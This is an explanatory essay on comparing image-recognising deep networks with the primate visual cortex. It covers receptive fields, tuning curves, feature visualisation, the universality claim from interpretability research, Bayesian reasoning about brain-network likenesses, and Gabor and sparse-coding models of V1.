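# Comparing artificial and biological vision: where neuroscience has helped and misled the interpretation of deep networks

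## What is compared when a network is set beside the visual brain

An image-recognising deep network is a program that takes in the brightness of every pixel of a picture and outputs a label, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". It computes the label through layers of small arithmetic elements. Engineers choose the number of elements and how they connect, but training on labelled pictures determines what each one responds to, so researchers have to find that out afterwards. Neuroscientists have faced much the same problem with the visual parts of the brain since the 1950s. Network researchers have borrowed neuroscientists' methods for probing one element at a time and their lists of features to look for. They also sometimes cite a finding in a cat or a monkey to support their ideas about what a network is doing.

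Researchers in both fields call their basic element a neuron. Here, *neuron* means the biological cell and *unit* means the artificial one.

### The ventral stream

Signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the middle of the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. In primates, a chain of areas called the ventral stream runs forward from V1 through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, reviewed the evidence that this chain supports object recognition. Damage near the start of the chain leaves an animal blind in part of its visual field, whereas some studies found that damage to IT can impair its ability to tell complex objects apart, though not every study did.

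Every neuron in this chain has a receptive field, the region of the retina or visual field over which one can influence the cell's firing (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962, *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*). In V1, V2 and V4, neighbouring neurons have neighbouring receptive fields, so each area contains a map of the visual field. The map is crude at the back of IT, and nobody has reported one further forward. Receptive fields also get larger along the chain. In three studies of IT that DiCarlo and colleagues cite, the average size was 10, 16.5 and 24.5 degrees of visual angle. A fist at arm's length covers about 10 degrees. Each area responds roughly 10 milliseconds after the one before, and a first wave of activity has spread through much of IT about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears.

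In the usual account, which *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* restates, V1 neurons respond to short oriented edges, some V4 neurons respond to the curvature of an object's boundary, and IT neurons respond to more complex shapes. The account is least precise about IT. One IT neuron that DiCarlo and colleagues present as typical responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 pictures of objects, and no obvious feature set those pictures apart. Some neurons respond to only one particular object, but they are the exception. Yet a weighted sum of the spike counts of a few hundred randomly chosen IT neurons can identify an object with high accuracy, even after it has moved or changed size. The population carries information that is hard to find in any single neuron, which makes it harder to explain a brain or a network one element at a time.

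Cats and mice have a V1 too, but the sequence V1, V2, V4, IT describes primates.

### Recording from neurons

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A fine metal electrode beside a cell can record each spike. Earlier physiologists had recorded the summed voltage of patches of cortex, but Hubel and Wiesel pointed out that this method could not separate areas smaller than about one square millimetre. Their tungsten electrodes could record single cells, but their sample was only 303 cells from 40 anaesthetised cats. An electrode's sample is also biased, because it includes only cells near the tip and experimenters easily overlook silent ones. Hubel and Wiesel kept shapes in front of the cat while they advanced the electrode, to help them detect some of these silent cells. Modern probes have hundreds of contacts, which increases the number of cells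 recorded more than it reduces the bias.

Calcium imaging detects the calcium that flows into a neuron when it fires. Experimenters make the neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium is present, and film the cortex through a microscope. They can record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once and see where each one is. But the glow outlasts the spike by a substantial fraction of a second, so spikes close together are hard to tell apart. The usual microscopes also reach only the upper millimetre or so of the brain.

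Much of the evidence on human visual areas comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), because it needs no surgery. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by several seconds, in blocks of tissue typically two or three millimetres across. Each block, or voxel, holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. If a voxel responds to both faces and houses, each of its neurons may respond to both, or some may respond to faces and others to houses. The voxel's average signal does not distinguish between these cases.

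Studying a network requires none of these compromises, because a researcher can read the exact output of every unit for any image, as often as she likes. Recordings from an animal capture only a sample of its neural activity, so when a property appears in the network but not in the animal, the recording method may have missed it.

### One unit of a convolutional network

Most of the networks in these comparisons are convolutional. A unit in the first layer takes a small patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts out the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

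r = max(0, Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, give this cut-off at zero, the rectified linear unit, as a common choice of threshold. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 (black) to 10 (white), that the bias is −5, and that the nine weights are those on the left:

```
 filter          patch A         patch B
 1  0 -1        10 10  0        10 10 10
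 1  0 -1        10 10  0        10 10 10
 1  0 -1        10 10  0         0  0  0
```

Patch A has a vertical border and is bright on the left. The left column contributes 3 × 10 = 30, the middle column has zero weight, and the right column subtracts 3 × 0 = 0. The bias of −5 lowers the sum to 25, which is the output. Patch B has a horizontal border, so each row sums to zero, the bias brings the total to −5, and the output is 0. The unit also outputs 0 for an evenly lit patch of any brightness and for the mirror image of patch A, whose weighted sum is −30.

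A convolutional layer applies the same filter of nine weights at every position. In an image three pixels high and six wide, where each row is 10 10 10 0 0 0, the filter fits in four places, and its outputs from left to right are 0, 25, 25, 0. If the border between the 10s and the 0s moves one pixel to the right, the outputs become 0, 0, 25, 25. These outputs form a *channel*, and in a picture of ordinary size they fill a grid. People who interpret convolutional networks usually treat a channel as one unit, because its outputs all respond to the same pattern in different places.

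Many networks then pool the outputs, keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. The largest of the four outputs is 25 both before and after the shift, so the pooled output does not change. This is a small example of *invariance*, in which a response stays nearly the same while the stimulus changes.

Each deeper layer applies the same operation to the channels of the layer below instead of to pixels. With 3 by 3 filters and no pooling, a second-layer unit depends on a 5 by 5 patch of the image and a third-layer unit on a 7 by 7 patch. Receptive fields therefore grow with depth, as they do along the ventral stream.

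Neuroscientists have long described V1 neurons with nearly the same formula, so a network unit resembles the standard model of a V1 neuron more closely than it resembles the neuron itself. In what DiCarlo and colleagues call linear-nonlinear models, a neuron adds and subtracts its inputs, and a fixed rule such as a threshold turns the total into a firing rate. When the result is also divided by the activity of nearby neurons, these models account for nearly all the response patterns at early stages, but by 2012 nobody had made them work far beyond V1.

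### Tuning curves

A tuning curve plots response against one property of the stimulus. To measure one for orientation, an experimenter finds a neuron's receptive field, shows a bar of light there at different angles, and counts the spikes at each angle. The curve peaks at the neuron's preferred orientation, and its narrowness is one measure of *selectivity*, or how much more strongly the neuron responds to some stimuli than to others.

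Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of their 303 cells as *simple*. A simple cell has excitatory and inhibitory strips side by side, like the columns of the filter above. For the most common kinds, rotating the stimulus by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 cells were *complex*. They also had a preferred orientation, but the exact position of the bar mattered less. One complex cell responded to a horizontal slit of light almost anywhere in a receptive field three degrees across, though it fired when the slit went off in the upper half and when it came on in the lower half.

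A neuron's spike count varies between showings of the same picture. The variation is roughly Poisson, meaning that the variance equals the mean, so a neuron that averages 9 spikes has a standard deviation of about 3 and will quite often give 6 or 12. Experimenters therefore show each picture several times and average the counts. For this neuron, averaging nine showings reduces the uncertainty in the mean count from about 3 spikes to 1.

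The same procedure works on a unit, without the repeats. Turning the border in patch A by 45 degrees leaves three pixels in the lower right corner dark and the rest bright, which lowers the weighted sum from 30 to 20 and the output from 25 to 15. At 90 degrees the output is 0. The outputs 25, 15 and 0 form half of a crude tuning curve, and turning the border in the opposite direction gives the same values for the other half.

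A tuning curve covers only the property that the experimenter thought to vary. Hubel and Wiesel began with light and dark round spots, and cells in the cat's cortex did not respond. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the period, recounts how in 1958, several hours into recording from one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the projector and the cell "went off like a machine gun" over the loudspeaker. The cell was responding to a faint line cast by the edge of the glass as it moved across the retina, not to the dot.

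### Feature visualisation

With a network there is a way to find an effective stimulus without guessing. Feature visualisation treats the image itself as the thing to adjust. A computer works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's response r, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Yang and Wang write the step as

x → x + η ∂r/∂x

where x is the image and η sets the step size. The procedure is gradient ascent, the reverse of training: training holds the images fixed and changes the weights, and here the weights stay fixed while the image changes.

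We can follow this by hand for the edge unit. We use the weighted sum before bias and threshold, because below the threshold the response is flat and the gradient is zero. We start from a grey image with every pixel at 5, where the sum is 0. Adding 1 to a pixel raises the sum by 1 in the left column, lowers it by 1 in the right column, and has no effect in the middle. With η = 1, each step therefore brightens the left column by 1 and darkens the right by 1. After five steps the sum is 30 and the image shows the filter's pattern, with the left column white, the middle grey and the right black.

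Nobody can tell from the weights which image most strongly drives a unit many layers up, so finding it requires computing back through every layer in between. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, describes the usual method, which starts from noise and adjusts the image to increase the response of a single unit, a whole channel or one of the output labels. The resulting image is at a peak of the response, but it doesn't show how quickly the response falls for a slightly different image, or whether an unrelated image drives the unit almost as strongly. A careful study of a unit therefore also needs tuning curves.

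Experimenters cannot compute the gradient of a living neuron's response, so they look for the stimuli that excite it most in other ways. They can search by trial and error, for instance with genetic algorithms that generate new stimuli from the most effective earlier ones. They can also train a network, called a *digital twin*, to predict the neuron's responses, then run gradient ascent on the network to find the neuron's *most exciting input*. Researchers use other measures for whole populations of neurons, such as *neural predictivity*, which is how accurately a weighted sum of a network's activations predicts recorded brain responses to new images.

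### Where the two systems differ physically

A network unit outputs one number per image, always the same for the same image, whereas a neuron fires spikes at irregular times. Treating the unit's number as a firing rate is a simplification, but it seems tolerable for object recognition. DiCarlo and colleagues report that fine spike timing in inferior temporal (IT) cortex adds no significant information about object identity beyond what spike counts over longer windows provide, although they do not think timing codes can be ruled out altogether.

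The lack of feedback in standard convolutional networks is harder to dismiss. In the brain, later visual areas send fibres back to earlier ones, and neurons within an area connect to one another, whereas these networks pass signals only forward, from image to label. According to *Beyond core object recognition*, a single forward sweep is largely enough to recognise an object in plain view rapidly, but partly hidden objects seem to require more processing. Lindsay therefore advises researchers comparing the behaviour of such networks with that of animals to show the animals each image briefly and follow it with a masking pattern, which cuts the later processing short.

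Cortex also has distinct cell types. A neuron either excites its targets or inhibits them (Dale's law), whereas a network unit can have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others. Lindsay notes that one can read a negative weight as an excitatory fibre ending on a local inhibitory cell, though this adds circuitry that the network does not have.

Then there is learning. Backpropagation, the standard training method, measures the error at the output and works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to it. For a purely linear network the error signal at layer l is

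∂L/∂r⁽ˡ⁾ = (W⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾)ᵀ ∂L/∂r⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾

where L is the error and W⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ holds the weights from layer l to the next. To adjust its own connections a neuron would need exact knowledge of connections further downstream, which is why, as Yang and Wang explain, neuroscientists consider the method biologically unrealistic. How much this matters depends on the claim. Lindsay suggests that one can regard backpropagation as a way of fitting a model, with no bearing on how an animal learns. On that view a trained network may still resemble an adult visual system, but its training is no evidence about infancy.

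### Likeness by design

Networks resemble cortex partly because an engineer copied it. Hubel and Wiesel had suggested that a complex cell collects the outputs of several simple cells with the same preferred orientation and slightly different positions. Fukushima (1980) turned this idea into a working program in *Neocognitron*. His S-cells stand for simple cells and his C-cells for complex ones. He stacked pairs of S and C layers so that later cells had larger receptive fields and responded to more complicated patterns. All the S-cells in one "cell-plane" had the same input weights, shifted in position.

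Fukushima acknowledged that the hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", because some fibres run straight from the lateral geniculate nucleus to complex cells, but he kept it as a sketch of the main flow of information. He also did not know whether real synapses develop under anything like his rule of identical weights. Lindsay states that the brain has no explicit weight sharing, though similar features appear across V1's map.

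Modern convolutional networks descend from this design. *Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a short history, shows the neocognitron's layout beside that of Yann LeCun's later convolutional network and notes how similar they are. The main change was in how the networks were trained. In 1989 researchers used backpropagation to train a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits, and in 2012 the eight-layer AlexNet sorted photographs into a thousand categories far more accurately than its rivals. InceptionV1, the 2014 classifier whose units researchers have studied most closely by hand, is also a convolutional network.

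Several similarities therefore cannot count as *convergence*, the appearance of the same property in systems that did not copy it from each other. These include receptive fields that grow with depth, detection of the same feature at every position, and tolerance to small shifts. Lindsay adds agreement with human labels, since people supplied the labels used to train the network. She asks for further matches that nobody engineered.

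A network's weights are the best candidates for comparison with the visual brain, but their starting values matter. Fukushima gave the neocognitron's S-cells starting weights with a faint preference for one orientation or another, so oriented cells in the trained network are unsurprising. Present-day networks start from random weights, so an oriented filter in one of them is a result of training.

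A network with random weights can also serve as a control. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* set a network beside the human brain, using fMRI to find where activity occurred and magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head, to find when. The architecture alone produced some similarity to the brain, but the order of the layers matched the order of the visual areas only after training on object categories. If an untrained copy of a network has the same property as the trained one, training did not produce it, and the network may share it with cortex only because of the design Fukushima took from Hubel and Wiesel.

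## Why findings about brains might help explain networks

A researcher who wants to know what a unit does can study the network directly, which is easier than studying an animal's brain. She can still use findings about brains in three ways. She can borrow a method, such as measuring tuning curves. She can borrow an idea of what to look for, such as searching a network for curve-selective units because physiologists have found curve-selective neurons. Or, if she already suspects that a unit detects curves, she can treat the existence of similar neurons in monkeys as evidence that she is right.

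These uses rest on different assumptions. A borrowed method only has to suit the kind of data that a network produces. A borrowed idea does little harm if it is wrong, because she can test it on the network the same afternoon. Using a resemblance as evidence requires a stronger assumption, that the resemblance would probably be absent if her reading of the unit were false.

### Borrowed methods

Many neuroscience methods have a counterpart in network research, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) compares them. Both fields use tuning curves and search for preferred stimuli. Physiologists can also silence a neuron with light (optogenetics) to learn what it contributes. The counterpart in a network is *ablation*, which means switching off a unit to see what the network can no longer do.

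Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI applied such methods to individual units of InceptionV1 in *Zoom In* (2020). They gave seven arguments that certain units detect curves. Some use what they call classic methods from visual neuroscience: collecting the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, showing it synthetic images, and plotting its tuning curve. Three others rely on reading the network's weights, whereas physiologists can seldom measure the strengths of the equivalent connections in a brain.

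Chris Olah, who had led the OpenAI team, explained in his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. Network researchers have complete, noise-free recordings and all the weights. Neuroscientists who map a connectome, the graph of which neurons connect to which, still do not know how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. Network researchers also have far fewer units to study, because a whole channel counts as one. On a generous definition, early vision in InceptionV1 has about 1,000 units, while human V1 has some 150 million neurons. Researchers can also all study the same network. Olah's colleagues all know unit 447 of layer 4c as a car detector, whereas a physiologist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses it, because probes cannot stay in indefinitely and animals die.

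Olah had a reservation about the most exciting inputs that experimenters compute for neurons. These images are optimised on a digital twin, a model of the neuron, so they may include features that excite the model but not the neuron. Everything in a feature visualisation is there because it raised the response of the network unit itself. When the two kinds of image look alike, the feature visualisation is therefore more reliable.

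Because of this ease of access, *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes using networks to test whether neuroscientists' methods work. Neuroscientists check that an analysis is mathematically sound, but rarely that it leads to a correct understanding of the system. A satisfying explanation may still be wrong, since "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding", in the words of the philosopher Carl Craver, whom Lindsay quotes.

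Lindsay proposes testing a method by applying it to a trained network, drawing a hypothesis from the result, and then altering the network to see whether the hypothesis holds. Her example is an imagined network that reads handwritten digits obscured by several kinds of visual noise. A method called demixed principal component analysis looks for patterns of activity across many units that vary with only the digit or only the noise. If every pattern varies with both, the researcher has learned nothing, and the method gets the lowest of Lindsay's four grades. It gets the second grade if the result gives some intuition but is too vague to suggest an experiment. If the patterns separate cleanly, the researcher can remove the noise patterns from the activity, which should help the network read the digits better. The method gets the third grade for suggesting this experiment, and the top grade only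 if the experiment comes out as predicted.

Lindsay prefers to test neuroscience's methods on trained networks rather than on hand-made data with a known answer, because such data favour methods that find the simple mechanisms people already expect. She also prefers networks to a simulated microprocessor, which other researchers had used for such a test, because a network has more in common with a brain.

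The test can be fair even if the network works differently from a brain. Lindsay argues that a good analysis should apply to any two species that perform the same task, and may reveal that they do it differently. She requires only that the data meet the method's assumptions. Data from a standard network do not always meet them. For example, neuroscientists study noise correlations, the variation that neurons share from one trial to the next, but a standard network has no such variation. Mineault and colleagues add that neuroscientists designed many of their tools to get estimates from noisy and partial recordings, and some of the most powerful ones to analyse feedback loops, which many networks lack. They suspect that network researchers may already have adopted much of what is useful.

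Even a method that works can answer only one kind of question. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) sort the methods of both fields by the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which they illustrate with a cash register. The *computational* level describes what the register does, which is add. The *algorithmic* level describes how it adds, for example in decimal with carrying, or in binary. The *implementation* level describes the physical parts that carry this out, such as gears or silicon. They place tuning curves and ablations at the implementation level, where they think most research on interpreting networks has stayed.

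Two systems can be alike at one level of analysis and differ at another. Image classifiers and people both name the objects in pictures, but the classifiers rely more on texture and people more on shape. He et al. treat this as a difference of algorithm, though they admit that one could just as well describe the classifier's task as recognising objects by texture, which would make the difference a computational one. Anyone who claims that a network "sees like a brain" therefore needs to specify the level at which the two are alike.

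### Borrowed ideas

Olah's essay notes that nobody knows everything an unexplained unit might be doing, so a researcher cannot list the possibilities and eliminate them one by one. Physiology provides some possibilities to start from, such as detecting oriented edges, curved boundaries or faces.

The list has gaps, partly because of limited equipment. As He and colleagues point out, early physiologists concentrated on single cells and simple stimuli because those were what they could measure. A network may well contain features that nobody has looked for in an animal. For instance, Olah's team did not expect the high-low frequency detectors they found in InceptionV1.

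A list can also narrow the choice of stimuli, so a researcher who expects curves can miss that the unit responds more strongly to something else. Feature visualisation and searches through large sets of photographs guard against this.

Researchers continue to borrow terms from neuroscience when they study language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) takes the term "global workspace" from theories about which brain activity people can report and reason with.

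### The universality claim

Anyone who uses a brain as evidence about a network needs a reason to expect the two to converge. Olah and colleagues offer one, which they call universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They use "feature" to mean something in the image, such as a curve, that a unit or combination of units responds to, and "circuit" to mean a group of features and the weights that connect them.

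Olah and colleagues present this as one of three speculative claims, and compare them with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept Schwann's first two claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating clearly, even at the risk of a similar mistake.

Researchers agree that networks trained on natural images learn edge filters in their first layer. Beyond that layer, Olah and colleagues saw a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, recur in AlexNet, two versions of Inception and the later residual networks. The same features appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of pictures of places, instead of ImageNet, the usual collection of pictures of objects. They call this evidence "anecdotal". They say better evidence would describe several features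 thoroughly, show that those same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many networks, and show that similar weights connect them each time.

The inference from networks to brains is even more tentative. *Zoom In* notes that biologists believe animals have curve detectors too, and calls this "significant cause for optimism". In an 80,000 Hours interview the following year, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared the recurring features to the similar anatomies of different animals. He found it more remarkable that the circuits recur than that the features do, and said it was tempting to think that "maybe the same things form also in humans".

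The networks the team compared are all convolutional and were all trained on photographs. They may agree because of this shared design and training, so their agreement is weak evidence about systems built and trained differently. A visual brain is such a system, apart from the parts of its design that engineers copied. Agreement between a network and a brain would therefore support universality better than agreement with another convolutional network.

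If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile what Olah and colleagues call a "periodic table of visual features", and much of what physiologists know would carry over to networks. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study each important network from scratch. Olah and colleagues also consider an intermediate possibility, in which some lessons transfer and others do not. A general argument for universality would then not show whether a particular lesson transfers.

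### Where the analogy misleads

Mineault and colleagues and He and colleagues both favour borrowing from neuroscience, but they list differences between brains and networks that can make it go wrong. Some of these are differences between neurons and network units. Real neurons, unlike units, exchange chemical signals, and a neuron's role can change a good deal from one situation to another. A physiologist who describes a neuron during one task may therefore have described only part of what it does.

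Brains and networks also differ in their spatial layout. Neurons with similar tuning often lie close together in cortex, and whole areas specialise, which helps physiologists find the part responsible for a function. An ordinary network has no such layout. Mineault and colleagues think that networks also pack their features together more densely than brains do. They suggest that learning rules in the brain may act more locally and so produce more separate parts. If they are right, finding a brain area for some function is only a weak reason to expect a matching group of units in a network, though specialised parts do sometimes form in networks that began with identical units.

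Genes constrain how brains develop, and related species inherit much of the same plan, so a finding in one mammal is a fair guide to another. Artificial networks don't inherit that plan. Cats and monkeys may share a property because they inherited it from a common ancestor, in which case finding it in both species provides hardly more evidence about a network than finding it in one.

In most comparisons, we also know far more about the effects of a network's unit than about those of a neuron. Researchers can replace a unit's activity on one picture with its activity on another, or delete a whole layer, and see how the output changes. They have only limited ways to do anything comparable in an animal.

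### How much a likeness is worth

Suppose that a researcher thinks a unit detects curves but has done few tests, so she gives her reading a probability of 0.5. She then learns that physiologists have described neurons in monkeys that respond in much the same way. If her reading is true, she would expect to find such a likeness with probability 0.9. Let q be the probability of finding it even if her reading is false. Bayes' rule gives

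P(true | likeness) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × q)

If q is 0.6, this comes to 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.6, and she has learned very little from the monkey. If q is 0.1, it comes to 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.9.

Counting cases gives the same result. If the reading is true for 100 of 200 units like this one, 90 of those 100 will have a likeness in the monkey. When q is 0.6, 60 of the 100 units with false readings will also have one, so 90 of the 150 likenesses go with true readings. When q is 0.1, only 10 of the units with false readings will have one, so the proportion is 90 out of 100. The researcher sees the same monkey evidence in both cases, but a unit that does something else is more likely to produce it when q is 0.6.

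The value of q can easily be high without anyone noticing. Suppose that physiologists have described 20 kinds of cell, and that on a rough test a misread unit has a 5 per cent chance of resembling any given kind. If these chances are independent, the probability that it resembles at least one kind is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. A researcher who searches the literature for a match and reports the one she finds is in roughly this position. A property can also match the brain whatever the unit does if engineers built it into the network, or if nearly any system would learn it from photographs.

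Failing to find similar neurons is also informative, under the same conditions. With q at 0.6, it would lower her confidence in her reading from 0.5 to 0.2. This assumes a 0.9 chance of finding a likeness if the reading is true. That chance could be lower, because electrodes sample few cells and a brain might manage without the feature altogether. If it were only 0.6, failing to find a likeness would leave her confidence at 0.5.

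The effect of the monkey evidence also depends on how confident she already was. If ablations, tuning curves and a look at the weights had already brought her to 0.95, the monkey evidence would raise her confidence to 0.97 with q at 0.6, or to 0.99 with q at 0.1. Because researchers can easily test a network directly, brain findings are most useful as evidence about units that nobody has yet tested well.

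### Four questions for each comparison

Nobody can measure q exactly for a real unit, but researchers can check several things that make an accidental likeness more or less probable.

A shared name is not enough. Olah and colleagues warn that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could respond to nearly the same photographs, because most pictures of dogs contain fur. Only pictures that separate the two, such as a patch of fur with no dog, would reveal the difference. The same thing can happen between a unit and a neuron, especially when the physiologist used simple shapes on a plain screen and the network researcher used photographs. So we should ask of every case: *is the tuning the same under the same stimuli?*

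Two systems with matching tuning curves may still respond differently to untested stimuli. Knowing how each is wired helps, because the wiring allows predictions about new stimuli, and a detailed match in wiring is less likely to be an accident. But we cannot infer the wiring from the tuning. He and colleagues cite precise studies of small biological circuits in which a wide range of connection patterns produced the same function. Comparing how a network and cortex are built therefore requires separate evidence about both. The network's weights supply at least part of that evidence. The wiring of cortex will often be unknown, and we should not count that as a match.

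A unit can also carry information that the rest of the system does not use. He and colleagues describe recordings in mice in which experimenters could read out what the animal was seeing or doing from neurons all over the brain, although they had not always shown that those neurons affected its behaviour. Lindsay reports that several studies of networks found that strongly selective units matter less to performance than neuroscientists' interest in selectivity would suggest. To test whether a unit plays the same role as neurons in the brain, researchers ablate the unit and damage or silence the neurons. The most convincing result is a double dissociation, in which damaging part A impairs task X but not task Y, and damaging part B impairs Y but not X. If researchers damage only A and find that only X is impaired, X may simply be the more fragile task.

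The last question is about q itself: *would the likeness be missing from systems that work differently?* An untrained copy of the network, the control described earlier, is one such system. Researchers can use it to test whether a likeness depends on training, but not whether other training would have produced the same likeness. To test that, they need networks trained on a different task or different pictures. If all of those networks have the property too, finding it in a monkey gives no reason to think that one of them works more like the monkey than the others do.

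## Oriented edge filters and the primary visual cortex

The best-known similarity between image networks and brains is in a network's first layer. Many of its filters are small patches of parallel light and dark stripes, each at its own angle, and they look much like the receptive fields physiologists have mapped in the primary visual cortex (V1).

### Simple cells and the Gabor function

Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells respond to an edge at one angle and in one place, while their complex cells respond to an edge at one angle even if its position shifts. Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019) point out in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* that many V1 neurons are neither. Some respond to a spot that contrasts with its surroundings, and others respond to features that nobody has identified.

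The usual mathematical description of a simple cell's strips is the Gabor function, a wave that fades out with distance from its centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The value g(x, y) is the weight that the cell gives to the point (x, y), measured from the centre of its receptive field. The angle θ rotates the pattern, and at θ = 0 the strips are vertical. The wavelength λ is the distance between the centres of neighbouring excitatory strips. The phase φ shifts the strips sideways. At 0° an excitatory strip runs down the centre with an inhibitory strip on each side, so the cell responds strongly to a thin bright line. At 90° the centre falls on the border between two strips, and the cell responds strongly to an edge. The width σ sets how fast the pattern fades, and so how many strips there are. The aspect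 ratio γ sets the pattern's shape, and a value of 0.5 makes it twice as long as it is wide.

With λ at 4 pixels, φ at 90° and a very slow fade, the formula gives the weights 1, 0, −1 across each row, which is the nine-weight edge filter from earlier. Real receptive fields follow the formula fairly closely. In *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024) found that Gabor functions were a good fit for most of the receptive fields they measured in cats.

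### How a complex cell can ignore phase

*Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* summarises the standard models, in which a simple cell is a Gabor filter followed by a threshold and a complex cell is built from Gabor filters whose outputs are squared. The squaring explains why a complex cell's response doesn't depend on the position of the stripes.

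Suppose that the animal sees a grating (evenly spaced light and dark stripes) with the same angle and wavelength as the Gabor. Its brightness varies as c · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ), where c is the contrast and ψ is the grating's phase, which changes as the stripes slide sideways. To get the filter's response, we multiply the grating by the Gabor and add up the products. Multiplying two cosines of the same wavelength gives a constant that depends on the difference between their phases, plus a wave with twice as many stripes. The positive and negative parts of that finer wave nearly cancel in the sum, which leaves

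r ≈ A c · cos(ψ − φ)

where A is a constant. A Gabor with φ = 0° therefore gives r₀ ≈ Ac · cos ψ, and a second one a quarter-cycle away, with φ = 90°, gives r₉₀ ≈ Ac · sin ψ. Squaring and adding them gives

r₀² + r₉₀² ≈ A²c² (cos²ψ + sin²ψ) = A²c²

The phase ψ has dropped out. With Ac = 10, the numbers are:

| Phase of the grating | r₀ | r₉₀ | Simple cell, max(0, r₀) | Complex cell, r₀² + r₉₀² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
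| 0° | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 30° | 8.7 | 5 | 8.7 | 100 |
| 90° | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 180° | −10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the grating turns to another angle, r₀ and r₉₀ both shrink, so the complex cell keeps its preferred orientation. Firing rates can't be negative, but r² equals max(0, r)² + max(0, −r)², so four simple cells with phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° can together supply the same total.

Few real neurons are close to ideal simple or complex cells. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) used models fitted to macaque neurons to measure how much each cell's response varies with phase, on a scale from 0 for an ideal complex cell to 1 for an ideal simple cell. About 28 per cent of the cells scored below 0.04 and only 16 per cent above 0.3.

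### The first two layers of a trained network

First-layer weights apply directly to pixels, so a researcher can display each unit's weights as a small colour picture and see which pattern it responds to most strongly. In trained image classifiers, most first-layer filters are either Gabor-like or colour-contrast filters. Gabor-like filters are largely black and white because they give a pixel's red, green and blue values about the same weight. Colour-contrast filters set one colour against its near-opposite, such as blue against yellow. For example, a filter that adds the blue value and subtracts half the red and half the green gives zero for every shade of grey.

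InceptionV1 has both kinds, though its filters are messier than those of other networks. This may be because its designers lacked later techniques for getting the training signal back to the early layers. Its Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights. A filter that responds to edges that are bright on the left doesn't respond to edges that are dark on the left, but its partner does.

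The second layer contains units that researchers call "complex Gabors", after complex cells. Each second-layer unit has a single weight for each first-layer channel, so its connections are easy to interpret. A complex Gabor unit has positive weights from several Gabor filters at similar angles, including both members of opposite pairs. It responds to an edge at its preferred angle more or less regardless of the edge's exact position and which side is dark.

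This is close to the arrangement of four simple cells, but without the squaring. If the four weights were equal, and ignoring the pooling between the two layers, the unit in our example would output |r₀| + |r₉₀|. This sum is 10 when the grating's phase is 0° and 14.1 when it is 45°, so the unit would be less phase-invariant than the ideal complex cell.

Physiology was useful here as a source of ideas, because researchers who knew the model of the complex cell knew which weights to look for, and they found them. Training also explains more of this pattern than it does of tolerance to small shifts, because the architecture doesn't require a unit to combine a filter with its opposite. But the weights match only a model of how complex cells are wired, which Hubel and Wiesel inferred from the cells' responses.

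### Edge filters without a recognition task

An animal and a classifier might both have edge filters because recognising objects requires them. However, a program that never has to recognise anything can learn much the same filters from photographs. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, showed this with a method that describes each small patch of a photograph as a sum of building blocks. The blocks bᵢ are patterns the size of the patch, and they are the same for every patch. The amounts aᵢ, which state how much of each block a patch contains, change from patch to patch. The program looks for blocks and amounts that minimise

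E = Σₓᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ(x, y)]² + β Σᵢ S(aᵢ/s)

where I(x, y) is the brightness of the patch at each pixel.

The first term, the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction from the blocks, keeps the description accurate. Without it, the program could minimize E by setting every amount to zero.

The second term penalises descriptions that use many blocks at once. Olshausen and Field tried several functions for S, including |x| and log(1 + x²), and got similar results. With S = |x| and s = 1, two blocks with amounts of 5 and 0 have a penalty of 5, while two blocks with amounts of 3.54 each have a penalty of 7.08, even though the squares add up to 25 in both cases. The penalty therefore favours using one block strongly over using two moderately, which makes the code *sparse*. The constant β sets how much accuracy the program gives up for sparseness, and s sets the scale on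 which it measures the amounts. Without the second term, the program would not favour edges, since many other sets of blocks could reconstruct the patches equally well.

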